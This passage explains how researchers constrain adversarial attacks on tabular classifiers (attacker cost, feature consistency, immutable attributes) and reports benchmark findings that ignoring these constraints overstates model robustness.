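A set can also contain the changes an attacker can afford. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Kireev and colleagues proposed considering both the cost and the benefit of changing each feature. Suppose a fraudster can make a payment look normal by using a new device for $10 or an old account for $60. Only the device is worth buying for a $50 fraud, but the fraudster could buy both for a $500 one. The set would then depend on each payment's value, which is often easier to estimate than a distance to a decision boundary.

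Other limits come from how the features relate to each other and what values they can take. If a social media account has 200 followers and follows 400 others, its ratio of followers to accounts followed is 0.5. An attacker who raises only the follower count to 300 must also change the ratio to 0.75. A weighted norm can make inconsistent combinations count as larger changes, but it doesn't rule them out. Erdemir and colleagues treated whole-number features in the spam data as continuous, so their attacks could also produce fractional follower counts.

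Some features shouldn't change at all. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He and Ouyang (2024) count how often attacks alter race, sex or marital status. An attack can keep these features fixed by leaving their columns out of its updates. In the formula, a fixed feature needs an infinite weight, because a weight of zero would let it change without limit.

*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for tabular data, found that ignoring such rules overstates robustness and can lead people to choose the wrong defence. Robustness is overstated even though the set is larger without the rules, probably because attacks that ignore them produce many impossible inputs. If the test discards those inputs, the attack appears to fail, even where a valid change would have fooled the model.

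It is less clear how to judge whether a person would find a change to a table suspicious. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that nobody had tested the proposed measures on people or compared them with one another, and it uses the ℓ2 norm because that is the most established one.
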